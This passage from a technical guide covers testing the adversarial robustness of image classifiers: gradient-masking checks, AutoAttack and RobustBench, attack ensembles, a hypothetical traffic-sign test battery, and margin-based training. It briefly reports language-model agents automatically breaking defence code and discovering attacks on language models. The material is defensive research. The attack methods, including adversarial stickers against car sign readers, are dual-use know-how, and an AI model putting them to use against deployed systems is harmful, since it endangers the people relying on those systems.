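| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | Someone with the weights could have run the black-box attack too |
| Many steps do no better than one | Later steps should correct the errors of the first |
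| An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to 0% | The attacker could replace the image with one of another class |
| Accuracy stays level or rises as ε grows | A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing |
| The loss surface is jagged | The slope at one point gives little information about the next |

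The second sign depends on how many steps the attack has already taken. If going from one step to 100 changes nothing on a deep network, the later gradients are probably useless, but an attack that gains nothing from going from 500 steps to 1,000 may simply have converged. A simple check for the third sign is a fixed-budget ℓ∞ attack at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

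A tester can inspect the loss surface by plotting the loss at $x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2$ for many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $d_1$ leads towards a known error and $d_2$ is a random direction at right angles to $d_1$. Repeating the plot with the defence's randomness fixed shows how much of the jaggedness comes from noise.

In the unstable TRADES run, the first sign revealed the masking. But a defence can pass all these checks and still be weak. Randomised defences are a particular risk, because they also disrupt the gradient-free attacks that would otherwise expose the masking.

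### Planting a known adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing the attack itself. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image:

1. Sample some points well inside the perturbation budget and at least one point exactly at its edge.
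2. Run all of them through the defended network, keeping every layer except the last.
3. Train a new two-class final layer that puts the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this modified model, starting from the clean image.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that fails is too weak. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the paper sets the pass mark at 95%. If random guessing with about the same number of queries does nearly as well, the test was too easy to be informative.

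The researchers applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences that stronger attacks can break, and it flagged eleven. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. With these statistics frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found the planted example every time and cut the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

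In one of the two misses, the attack worked but the evaluation gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test did not reveal this because the modified model classifies every clean image correctly. In the other miss, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

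Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Failing it does not prove that the defence works or that the attack is useless. Four of the improved attacks failed the test although they had broken the real defences. They had probably missed some errors.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, 2024) shows how these techniques combine. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise to each, and feeds the stack to a network. Separate classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their logits. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting value across the layers from all of that class's values. The final score for a class is its third-highest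 value across the layers.

The defence needed no adversarial training and did well against AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that a person could recognise as features of the target class, a property that researchers associate with robust models. This seemed to show that the model's gradients were useful for attacking it.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, were not convinced. The loss surface was full of spikes. Holding the randomness fixed made it much smoother but left a large local minimum, which suggested that noise was only part of the problem. In the planted-example test, the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

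They then built an adaptive attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the corrected results were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, on a copy that replaces CrossMax with a plain average, then transferred | 32.6% |
| With gradients also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| With further refinements | 11.3% |
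| Best result | 10.9% |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because the large number of steps averaged out some of the noise. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the largest single drop in accuracy, 21.4 points. CrossMax makes each class's score depend on only a handful of logits, and a tiny change in the input can alter which ones. A plain average uses all of them, which gives the search a steadier direction. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The figures come from 100 test images, so the final accuracy has a standard error of about three points, far too small to explain the fall from the original 61.8%.

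The first version of the critique wrongly reported an even lower figure, 3.5%. Its attack ended with several rounds of extra PGD steps on the full defence. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the code limited each round's change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. When Fort reran the code, the total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255.

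Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their perturbations had been about ten times too large, and corrected the paper. As a safeguard, they also began using one script to create the adversarial images and another to check them. Any test team can do the same. The checking script should need only the original images, the altered images and the defence, so that it doesn't rely on the attack code's record of where the search began.

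Fort maintains that the defence has some value, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what the image shows. At a lecture, the audience classified an altered image of a house as a road and an altered image of the sea as a mountain, as the model had. This is weak evidence about the other altered images, because the audience saw only two and chose from a short list of classes. A proper test would show people a random sample of the altered images and let them answer freely.

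Recognisable attack patterns were a poor reason to trust the defence, whatever such a test found. Robust models often produce them, but this model did too, even though most of its apparent robustness came from masking.

### How far testers can automate adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested. There is good evidence that no fixed strategy works against every defence, but this doesn't mean that software cannot choose between strategies.

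The search for the altered image has been automatic from the start. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that simple algorithms such as PGD break these defences far more effectively than any human could by hand. The expert still had to decide which part to replace and which loss to use.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated some of those decisions. Their tool first tries removing layers or applying BPDA wherever possible in the network. It then searches combinations of known attacks, losses and settings, testing many on a few images and keeping the best for larger samples. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or slightly better on the others. The tool can only recombine techniques people have already put into it.

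Language-model agents can also read the defence and write new code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents 51 defence implementations from research repositories and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it did better on the real code, and the researchers recorded how far it got:

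| Stage completed | Defences, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and return class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working many-step attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. Old software was a major obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow library. But some failures were closer to the problem Tramèr and colleagues described. When a defence's obfuscated gradients pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right fix.

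The results improved within months. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. Both figures are well over a year old, and current agents can probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that discovered white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

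The 2020 claim is therefore too strong. Software can now design adaptive attacks against a substantial share of defences, including some in untidy research code. In the March 2025 tests, an agent's attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees per defence, so there is little reason to leave it out.

A failed attempt is much harder to interpret. If the agent never got the defence to run, or never obtained a useful gradient, its failure is no evidence of robustness. The log should record which stage the agent reached, and a person who understands the defence should take over from there. Successful attempts also need checking with the same separate script that measures every altered input against the original.

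## Assembling a battery within a compute budget

An adaptive attack needs a person or an agent to study the defence first. The rest of a battery can run unattended, so compute is its main limit. The usual starting point is AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein published in 2020.

### AutoAttack and its four parts

AutoAttack takes a model, a norm and a single value of ε, and the tester has nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in order:

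1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 steps. Each run aims at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, in nine runs of 100 steps aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, in one run of 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image that none of the four attacks breaks takes about 200 + 1,800 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 9,700 queries, while one that the first attack breaks takes at most 200. The total therefore depends mainly on how robust the model is. Scionis and colleagues measured averages from 183 to 7,566 queries per image across 30 defended models and three norms.

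The four parts fail on different models. The table shows robust accuracy under each part and under all four together, for four of the models that Croce and Hein tested with ℓ∞ attacks:

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 model A | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 model B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
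| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

An evaluation that ran only the first attack on model A would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy for a model with no robustness. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. On its worst model, it came within 12 points of the best single attack, while each of the other three fell at least 59 points short on at least one model.

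Attacks are stronger when they target particular classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD beat five restarts of the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points. The targeted runs used nearly twice as many steps, which probably explains part of the gain.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the one reported in the original paper. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the paper's, which came from PGD with 180 restarts.

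For defences that use random numbers, the researchers averaged each gradient over 20 draws and dropped FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can undo the error. In nine tests of such defences, the measured robust accuracy was always lower than the published figure, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points.

They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

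### How RobustBench uses it

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks models using AutoAttack, and Scionis and colleagues confirm that it still does so in 2026. It fixes the perturbation budgets at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The organisers run the standard test themselves instead of accepting the developers' figures.

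They also accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when classifying an image. Any model that fails one of these conditions needs its own adaptive attack. The traffic-sign classifier meets all three by itself, but the complete car does not, because it first compresses each frame and compression has no useful gradient.

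AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible model. The k-winners-take-all model had 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. In response, they added a software warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks. If a later attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate "best known" column.

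AutoAttack works well for comparing research models, but it has three limitations for a team with a product to release. It tests only one ε at a time. Its settings are fixed, so the team can't choose a rougher estimate that uses less compute or a tighter one that uses more. Its output also doesn't show how far the result might be from the worst case.

### Scoring attacks by how close they come to the best result

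AttackBench deals with the last of these by comparing each attack with a large pool of others. Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. Together these distances give a robustness curve $\rho_*(\varepsilon)$, which is the lowest that the pool can produce. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero, and let $A_a$ be the area under the curve of attack $a$ up to that point:

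$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon, \qquad \text{optimality}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

$\rho(0)$ is accuracy on unmodified images, so $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded. For a model with 90% accuracy and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, this area is 0.09. If the area under the pool's curve is 0.030 and the area under the attack's is 0.036, the attack scores $(0.09 - 0.036)/(0.09 - 0.030) = 90\%$. The published ranking averages this score over several models.

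A score of 100% means that no attack in the pool did better on any image. It can't reveal errors that they all missed.

No attack reached 100% on average, which is a good reason to combine them. On CIFAR-10 the best single attacks scored 98.4% under ℓ0, 93.2% under ℓ1, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient so that its raw size doesn't determine the step, and none uses a fixed step size.

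The comparison of 102 implementations also showed that an attack's score can depend heavily on which implementation a tester uses. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART started the attack from five random points by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the search could reach smaller perturbation budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1%, compared with 97.0% for the AdvLib version, which used the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy.

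Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. One library's DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and one version of FMN crashed while projecting a change back inside its budget. An attack that runs at a quarter of its strength is harder to notice than a crash, because it gives no error message and makes the model look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the work, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn against using off-the-shelf attacks without validation, especially in safety-critical or regulatory settings.

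A team can validate downloaded attack code by running it on a public RobustBench model and checking that the result is close to the published figure. It should do this before attacking its own model, whose true robustness is unknown.

### Adding attacks by gain per query

Scionis and colleagues use the same score to build ensembles. They call the pool's lowest curve the attack frontier, and they look for the combination of attacks that comes closest to it within a fixed number of queries. Trying every combination would take too long, so they add attacks greedily. At each step they consider giving some attack $a$ more queries, from $q_a$ up to $\hat q$, and calculate

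$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{new optimality} - \text{old optimality}}{\hat q - q_a}.$$

A greedy search makes the change with the largest gain per query, recalculates the gains, and repeats until the budget runs out or nothing improves the score. Suppose an ensemble scores 94%. Another 200 queries of FMN would raise it to 95%, and 1,000 queries of Auto-PGD would raise it to 97%. FMN gains 0.5 points per 100 queries and Auto-PGD only 0.3, so the search adds FMN first. Auto-PGD's gain may then shrink, because FMN has already found some of the same errors.

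The pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks. One was a new version of Auto-PGD that changes its perturbation budget during the run, much as FMN does. Each attack could restart from random points or aim at particular classes, with at most 1,000 queries per run. The researchers built the ensembles on 17 defended models and recorded them at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each tier extends the one before, so a team can start with the smallest and continue later without wasting work. Under ℓ∞, the smallest tier uses 800 queries on FMN, 800 on the new Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 2,400 on the same attack with DLR.

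They then compared the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 other models:

| Norm | Models on which the ensemble did at least as well over the whole curve | Models on which it did at least as well at the reference ε | Average robust accuracy at the reference ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
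| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so AutoAttack keeps a slight lead under ℓ∞ at the budget it was designed for. With 1,000 test images per model, 0.2 points is two images. The largest differences on single models favor different attacks. On one ImageNet model under ℓ2, the ensemble cut accuracy to 16.8% with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack stopped at 20.3%. On another model under ℓ∞, AutoAttack reached 32.2% with an average of 3,244 queries, while the ensemble was still at 33.1% after 12,000.

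The whole-curve score favours the ensembles because it measures closeness to a frontier that comes from their own pool. The researchers also had to draw AutoAttack's curve by joining ten points with straight lines, which overstates the area wherever the true curve dips below those lines. The comparison at the reference ε puts the ensembles at a disadvantage, because they had to do well at every budget. AutoAttack is still hard to beat for one justified ℓ∞ budget, but the ensembles are the better choice for a curve, or for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

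More seriously, the pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, a limitation Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has masked gradients, the ensemble could get a high optimality score even when its curve is badly wrong, so testers need to add a gradient-free attack.

### Ranking models when the order depends on ε

When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, each of the ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking. One model led another by almost nine points at 4/255 but fell behind it at larger budgets. This was the only ℓ∞ pair they saw change order above the reference budget, so most of the movement probably happens below it, where accuracy on unmodified images still matters a lot.

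Their alternative ranks models by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area under a curve made from the best model for each image. This avoids having to choose ε but gives every budget equal weight, including budgets that no attacker in the threat model has. The traffic-sign team has grounds for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so it should rank candidates at that budget and use the rest of the curve to check whether a slightly larger one would change which model it picks.

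Ranking models takes fewer queries than measuring exact figures. The area ranking was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, and changed only slightly in the other two. A team can therefore use the 4,000-query tier to choose between candidate models and save the full budget for the model it intends to release.

Some candidates can go even sooner. More queries can only lower a measured curve. If candidate B's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below incumbent A's curve after 12,000, then

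$$\rho_B^{12k}(\varepsilon) \le \rho_B^{4k}(\varepsilon) < \rho_A^{12k}(\varepsilon),$$

and B can't catch up however long its test continues. Scionis and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 model trained on three norms, which they could drop under ℓ∞ after a third of the full budget. The rule works only for rejection. A candidate that looks better after 4,000 queries may still fall below the incumbent later.

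The rule also assumes that the incumbent's curve is accurate. That curve is an upper bound too, and if the incumbent masks its gradients, the rule will keep rejecting better models. The incumbent should therefore have been tested with the strongest attacks available, including Square Attack and an adaptive attack. A candidate that does worse under ℓ∞ attacks may still do better against stickers, so the team should apply the rule to the hazards it cares about most.

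### The traffic-sign battery

For the hypothetical car, the team collects 1,000 test images of stop signs and speed-limit signs, because the true sign in all 95 harmful confusions is one of these. The team has one graphics processor that handles 2,000 queries a second. At 12,000 queries per image, the full ℓ∞ ensemble takes 12 million queries, or 100 minutes, and each additional norm would take another 100 minutes.

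| Attack | Purpose | Limit on the change | Queries | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ensemble in three tiers | Robustness curve for differences between cameras | None; read the curve at 4/255 | 12 million | After 4,000 per image if the model is already below the incumbent; otherwise when a new tier lowers accuracy at 4/255 by less than 0.5 points |
| AutoAttack | Second opinion at the justified budget, with a gradient-free check | ℓ∞, 4/255 | At most 9.7 million | At the end of the run; if the Square Attack warning appears, investigate before continuing |
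| Targeted Auto-PGD | Misread speed limits | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 1.4 million | After trying all seven wrong limits for each image |
| Grid of rotations and shifts | Leaning posts, loose brackets, imprecise detector | ±15°, ±4 pixels | 2.5 million | After all 2,511 combinations |
| Colour and lighting search | Low sun, wrong exposure | Gains 0.7 to 1.3, power 0.6 to 1.6 | 1 million | After 1,000 settings, the later ones close to the worst so far |
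| Fog and compression sweeps | Poor visibility, busy camera link | Visibility down to 100 m; quality 60 to 95 | 0.1 million | After 100 visibilities and 36 quality settings |
| White-box stickers | Attacker with stolen weights | Two stickers, 10% of the face | 36.5 million | After five restarts per design |
| Stickers designed on a substitute model | Attacker without the weights | The same | 6.4 million | After the ten most dangerous confusions |
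| Adaptive attack through the compression step | Errors that compression hides from the other attacks | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 4 million | When it finds at least 95% of planted examples and doubling the steps breaks no more images |

The total is about 74 million queries, or just over ten hours. White-box stickers take half of that. The team needs 57 designs: one that makes the car misread a stop sign as anything else, and one for each of the 56 confusions between speed limits. Each design takes 1,000 steps. Each step averages across 64 simulated views, with a forward and a backward pass for each view, so one run takes 128,000 queries and five restarts take 640,000. The views should include fog, low sun and compression, which also covers most of the combined hazards. A finished design still has to win the vote over a simulated drive.

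If ten hours is too long, the team should save time on the stickers. Running every design once takes about an hour, and the team can then use the remaining restarts on the confusions that came closest to succeeding. This applies gain per query within the sticker row. The team shouldn't use gain per query to move effort between rows, because an image that fails in fog can't replace evidence about stickers, however few queries it took to find.

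The targeted row is still useful after AutoAttack, because AutoAttack counts any misclassification as a success and the nine classes it targets may not include the dangerous ones.

Running later attacks only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break saves a lot of compute, but it doesn't show whether the later attacks would have broken the other images too. Before removing an attack from the battery, the team should run all the attacks on the same 100 images and compare the complete results.

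The adaptive row has a small query budget, 20,000 queries for each of 200 images, because the attack mainly requires the engineer's time. It uses BPDA to approximate gradients through the compression and averages them over 20 quality settings at each of 500 steps. If the team later adds a defence, this row will need a larger budget.

### Cheap screening without attacks

With 20 candidate models, even the 4,000-query tier would take 11 hours. Several measures promise to rank models without attacking them. *RDI* (2025) proposes one that needs only a single forward pass for each unmodified image. It takes the output of a late layer of the network and groups the images by predicted class. It then compares two average distances: $D_{\text{within}}$, from each image to the centre of its class, and $D_{\text{between}}$, from each class centre to the centre of them all:

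$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}}{\max(D_{\text{between}}, D_{\text{within}})}.$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when classes are tight and well separated. Calculating it took about a thirtieth as long as a PGD test, and the paper reports that it correlates strongly with attack results.

That correlation comes from six or seven image models per dataset and fairly weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack took ten steps of 0.0025 at a stated budget of 0.1, so it could move a pixel value by only a quarter of the budget from its starting point. The measure is also limited in principle because it uses only unmodified images. Two networks with identical outputs on those images get identical scores, even if a tiny change to any image fools only one of them.

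Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, runs a modified version of this measure, together with a detector for gradient masking, before a full attack suite. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the ranking agreed well with AutoAttack's (Kendall correlation 0.82). Ten models is a small sample, and Talluri acknowledges tuning the detector's thresholds on the same leaderboard.

The masking detector looks even less reliable. It flags a model when the average gradient is large, but in one common form of masking the gradient shrinks to almost nothing. It flagged the two least robust of the ten models. Croce and Hein's results suggest that one of those two was not masking its gradients, because targeted Auto-PGD, which uses gradients, left only 43.2% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack, which does not, left 53.3%.

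Such scores might help decide which candidate to test first, but the evidence for them is too weak to justify ruling one out. Running a real attack on fewer images is a better use of a small budget. The 4,000-query tier on 100 images takes 200 seconds per model, or a little over an hour for all 20. At 60% robust accuracy the standard error is about five points, which is precise enough to identify the clearly weak candidates. Candidates within about ten points of the leader then go on to the full 1,000 images.

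## Defences that move the decision boundary and defences that suppress small noise

An attack tests a defence fairly only if it searches where the defence is supposed to help. Boundary defences aim to increase the distance at which an input fails. Small-noise defences, a working category that overlaps with the first, aim to keep the output stable within a small region around the input, whatever happens further out.

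In the earlier two-value model, a change of ℓ2 length $r$ in the worst direction lowers the logit gap to $2 - 5r$, so the model fails at $r = 0.4$. A boundary defence would aim to increase that distance. A small-noise defence with a budget of 0.1 would have little to improve, because changes within that budget never lower the gap below 1.5. An attacker who could make a change of length 0.5 would still succeed.

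### Giving each input its own budget

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, set out to increase margins directly. Their max-margin adversarial (MMA) training solves

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\big) + \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} J_\theta(x_j, y_j) \Big\}.$$

For training inputs that the model currently gets right (the set $S^+$), training maximises the margin $d_\theta$ up to a cap, $d_{\max}$. For inputs the model gets wrong ($S^-$), it minimises an ordinary classification loss $J_\theta$, weighted by β.

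Training can't differentiate a deep network's margin directly. Ding and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, lowering the loss at the nearest error increases the margin. The practical algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Attack each correctly classified image with PGD, using the budget stored for that image.
2. Search along the direction PGD found for the point where the prediction changes.
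3. Store the distance to that point as the image's new budget.
4. Train on the point if it is closer than $d_{\max}$, and on the unmodified images as well.

The unmodified images in the last step also help the attack. Without them, the loss surface became so flat that PGD had trouble finding errors to train on.

Fixed-budget training has no such link to the margin. Suppose the two-value model trains with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, where its gap is −2. An update that changes the line from $2 - 5r$ to $3 - 5r$ increases the margin from 0.4 to 0.6, while one that changes it to $0.6 - 2r$ reduces the margin to 0.3. Both updates raise the gap at 0.8 to −1, so they lower the training loss by the same amount.

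Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this for training on the logit gap. Training with a fixed perturbation budget ε increases the margin if ε equals the margin, and increases a lower bound on the margin if ε is smaller. If ε is larger, training increases only an upper bound, so the margin may stay the same or shrink.

Their CIFAR-10 tests under ℓ∞ support the theory. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all 320 attacks, which combined PGD on the model itself with adversarial examples transferred from 31 other models.

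| Training method | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD, ε = 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| MMA, cap of 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

PGD training with a perturbation budget of 24/255 learned almost nothing, with accuracy close to the 10% expected from random guessing. When the budget was increased gradually over 50 epochs, the same method reached 58.4% accuracy on unmodified images. MMA training worked with an even larger cap on the budget because it kept smaller budgets for images that could not reach the cap.

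MMA training is therefore useful for a team that can't justify one value of ε, but it isn't clearly the most robust method here. TRADES did better at every tested budget up to 12/255, and MMA led by less than two points at larger ones. The tests predate AutoAttack, so the true figures may be lower.

### Using DeepFool to measure the margin during training

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, describe a different way to increase margins. Their earlier method, Deep Defense, runs DeepFool on every training image and adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

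$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S^+} R\big(-c\,\|\Delta_i\|_p\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S^-} R\big(d\,\|\Delta_j\|_p\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images and $\Delta_i$ is the change that DeepFool finds for image $i$. The positive constants $c$ and $d$ weight the two groups, and $R$ controls how much each image counts within its group. Minimising the penalty lengthens the changes for correctly classified images and shortens them for misclassified images, for which DeepFool searches for the true class.

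One DeepFool step has ℓ2 length $|g(x)|/\|\nabla g(x)\|_2$, where $g$ is the logit gap. Training can lengthen the step by increasing the gap or by making it less sensitive to the input. Doubling every logit leaves the length unchanged, because the gap and its gradient both double. Training that uses the gradient's size has to differentiate the gradient, and Yan and colleagues consider these second derivatives essential.

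The penalty averages over images, which is a weakness because a good average can hide some very small margins. In a simple linear case, with $R(t) = t$ and equal numbers of images in two separable classes, the best weights depend only on the centres of the classes, so an image far from the boundary counts as much as one almost on it. The later method, adversarial margin maximization (AMM), changes how the penalty combines the images. However, its main experiments measure accuracy on unmodified images, which is weak evidence of robustness.

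DeepFool is also a poor test for a model trained this way, because training has lengthened the path that DeepFool takes to the decision boundary, and a stronger search may find a shorter one.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* that using the same ε for every image widens some margins unnecessarily and reduces accuracy on unmodified images. They rank correctly classified images by DeepFool distance, divide them into groups, and give each group its own ε for training. If ten images have distances of 1 to 10, in units of 1/255, the closest four all get an ε of 4, the largest distance in their group. The next three get 6, their group's average distance, and the last three get 8, their group's smallest. Misclassified images get an ε of zero. The method uses boundary distances to limit margins as well as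 to widen them.

### How TRADES splits the error

Robust accuracy mixes two kinds of failure, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate them:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unmodified inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The TRADES objective has one term for each, and β weights the boundary term.

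The split shows where TRADES gains. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD, the errors were:

| Training method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training by Mądry and colleagues | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

TRADES reduced boundary error by 12 points but increased natural error by 2.4 points. On a smaller network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased natural error from 8.7% to 18.3% and cut boundary error from 64.8% to 31.1%. These boundary errors are lower bounds.

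The paper also gives an example in which a useless model has a lower robust error than a perfect one. Inputs lie on a line, and the true label alternates between intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the inputs, but it has no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%. Testers should therefore report natural and boundary errors separately.

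TRADES belongs in both categories. Its penalty keeps the output stable within ε, as a small-noise defence does, but Zhang and colleagues intend it to push the decision boundary away from the training data. The objective does not require a margin larger than ε.

Measured robustness also depends heavily on the choice of attack. In the TRADES paper's tests, the β = 6 model had 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 61.4% under DeepFool and 81.2% under Carlini-Wagner. Ding and colleagues ran 320 attacks on what appears to be the same model, with almost the same perturbation budget, and its accuracy fell to 52.9%. PGD can also overestimate the robustness of unstable TRADES runs, so the test battery should include Square Attack.

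### Noise augmentation and randomised smoothing

Noise augmentation trains the model on copies of each image with random noise added. It is a sensible defence against sensor noise but gives almost no protection against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that, like TRADES, penalises the difference between the model's outputs for an image and an altered copy, but the copy was altered with random Gaussian noise instead of an attack. The resulting model was 94.6% accurate on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 0.15% accurate under PGD attack.

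Randomised smoothing instead takes a majority vote over noisy copies at prediction time. If the top class has probability at least $p_A$ and the runner-up at most $1 - p_A$, the certified ℓ2 radius of Cohen and colleagues simplifies to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p_A$ = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74. The certified radius is about a third of that, so it covers every change of up to about 2.7/255 per value.

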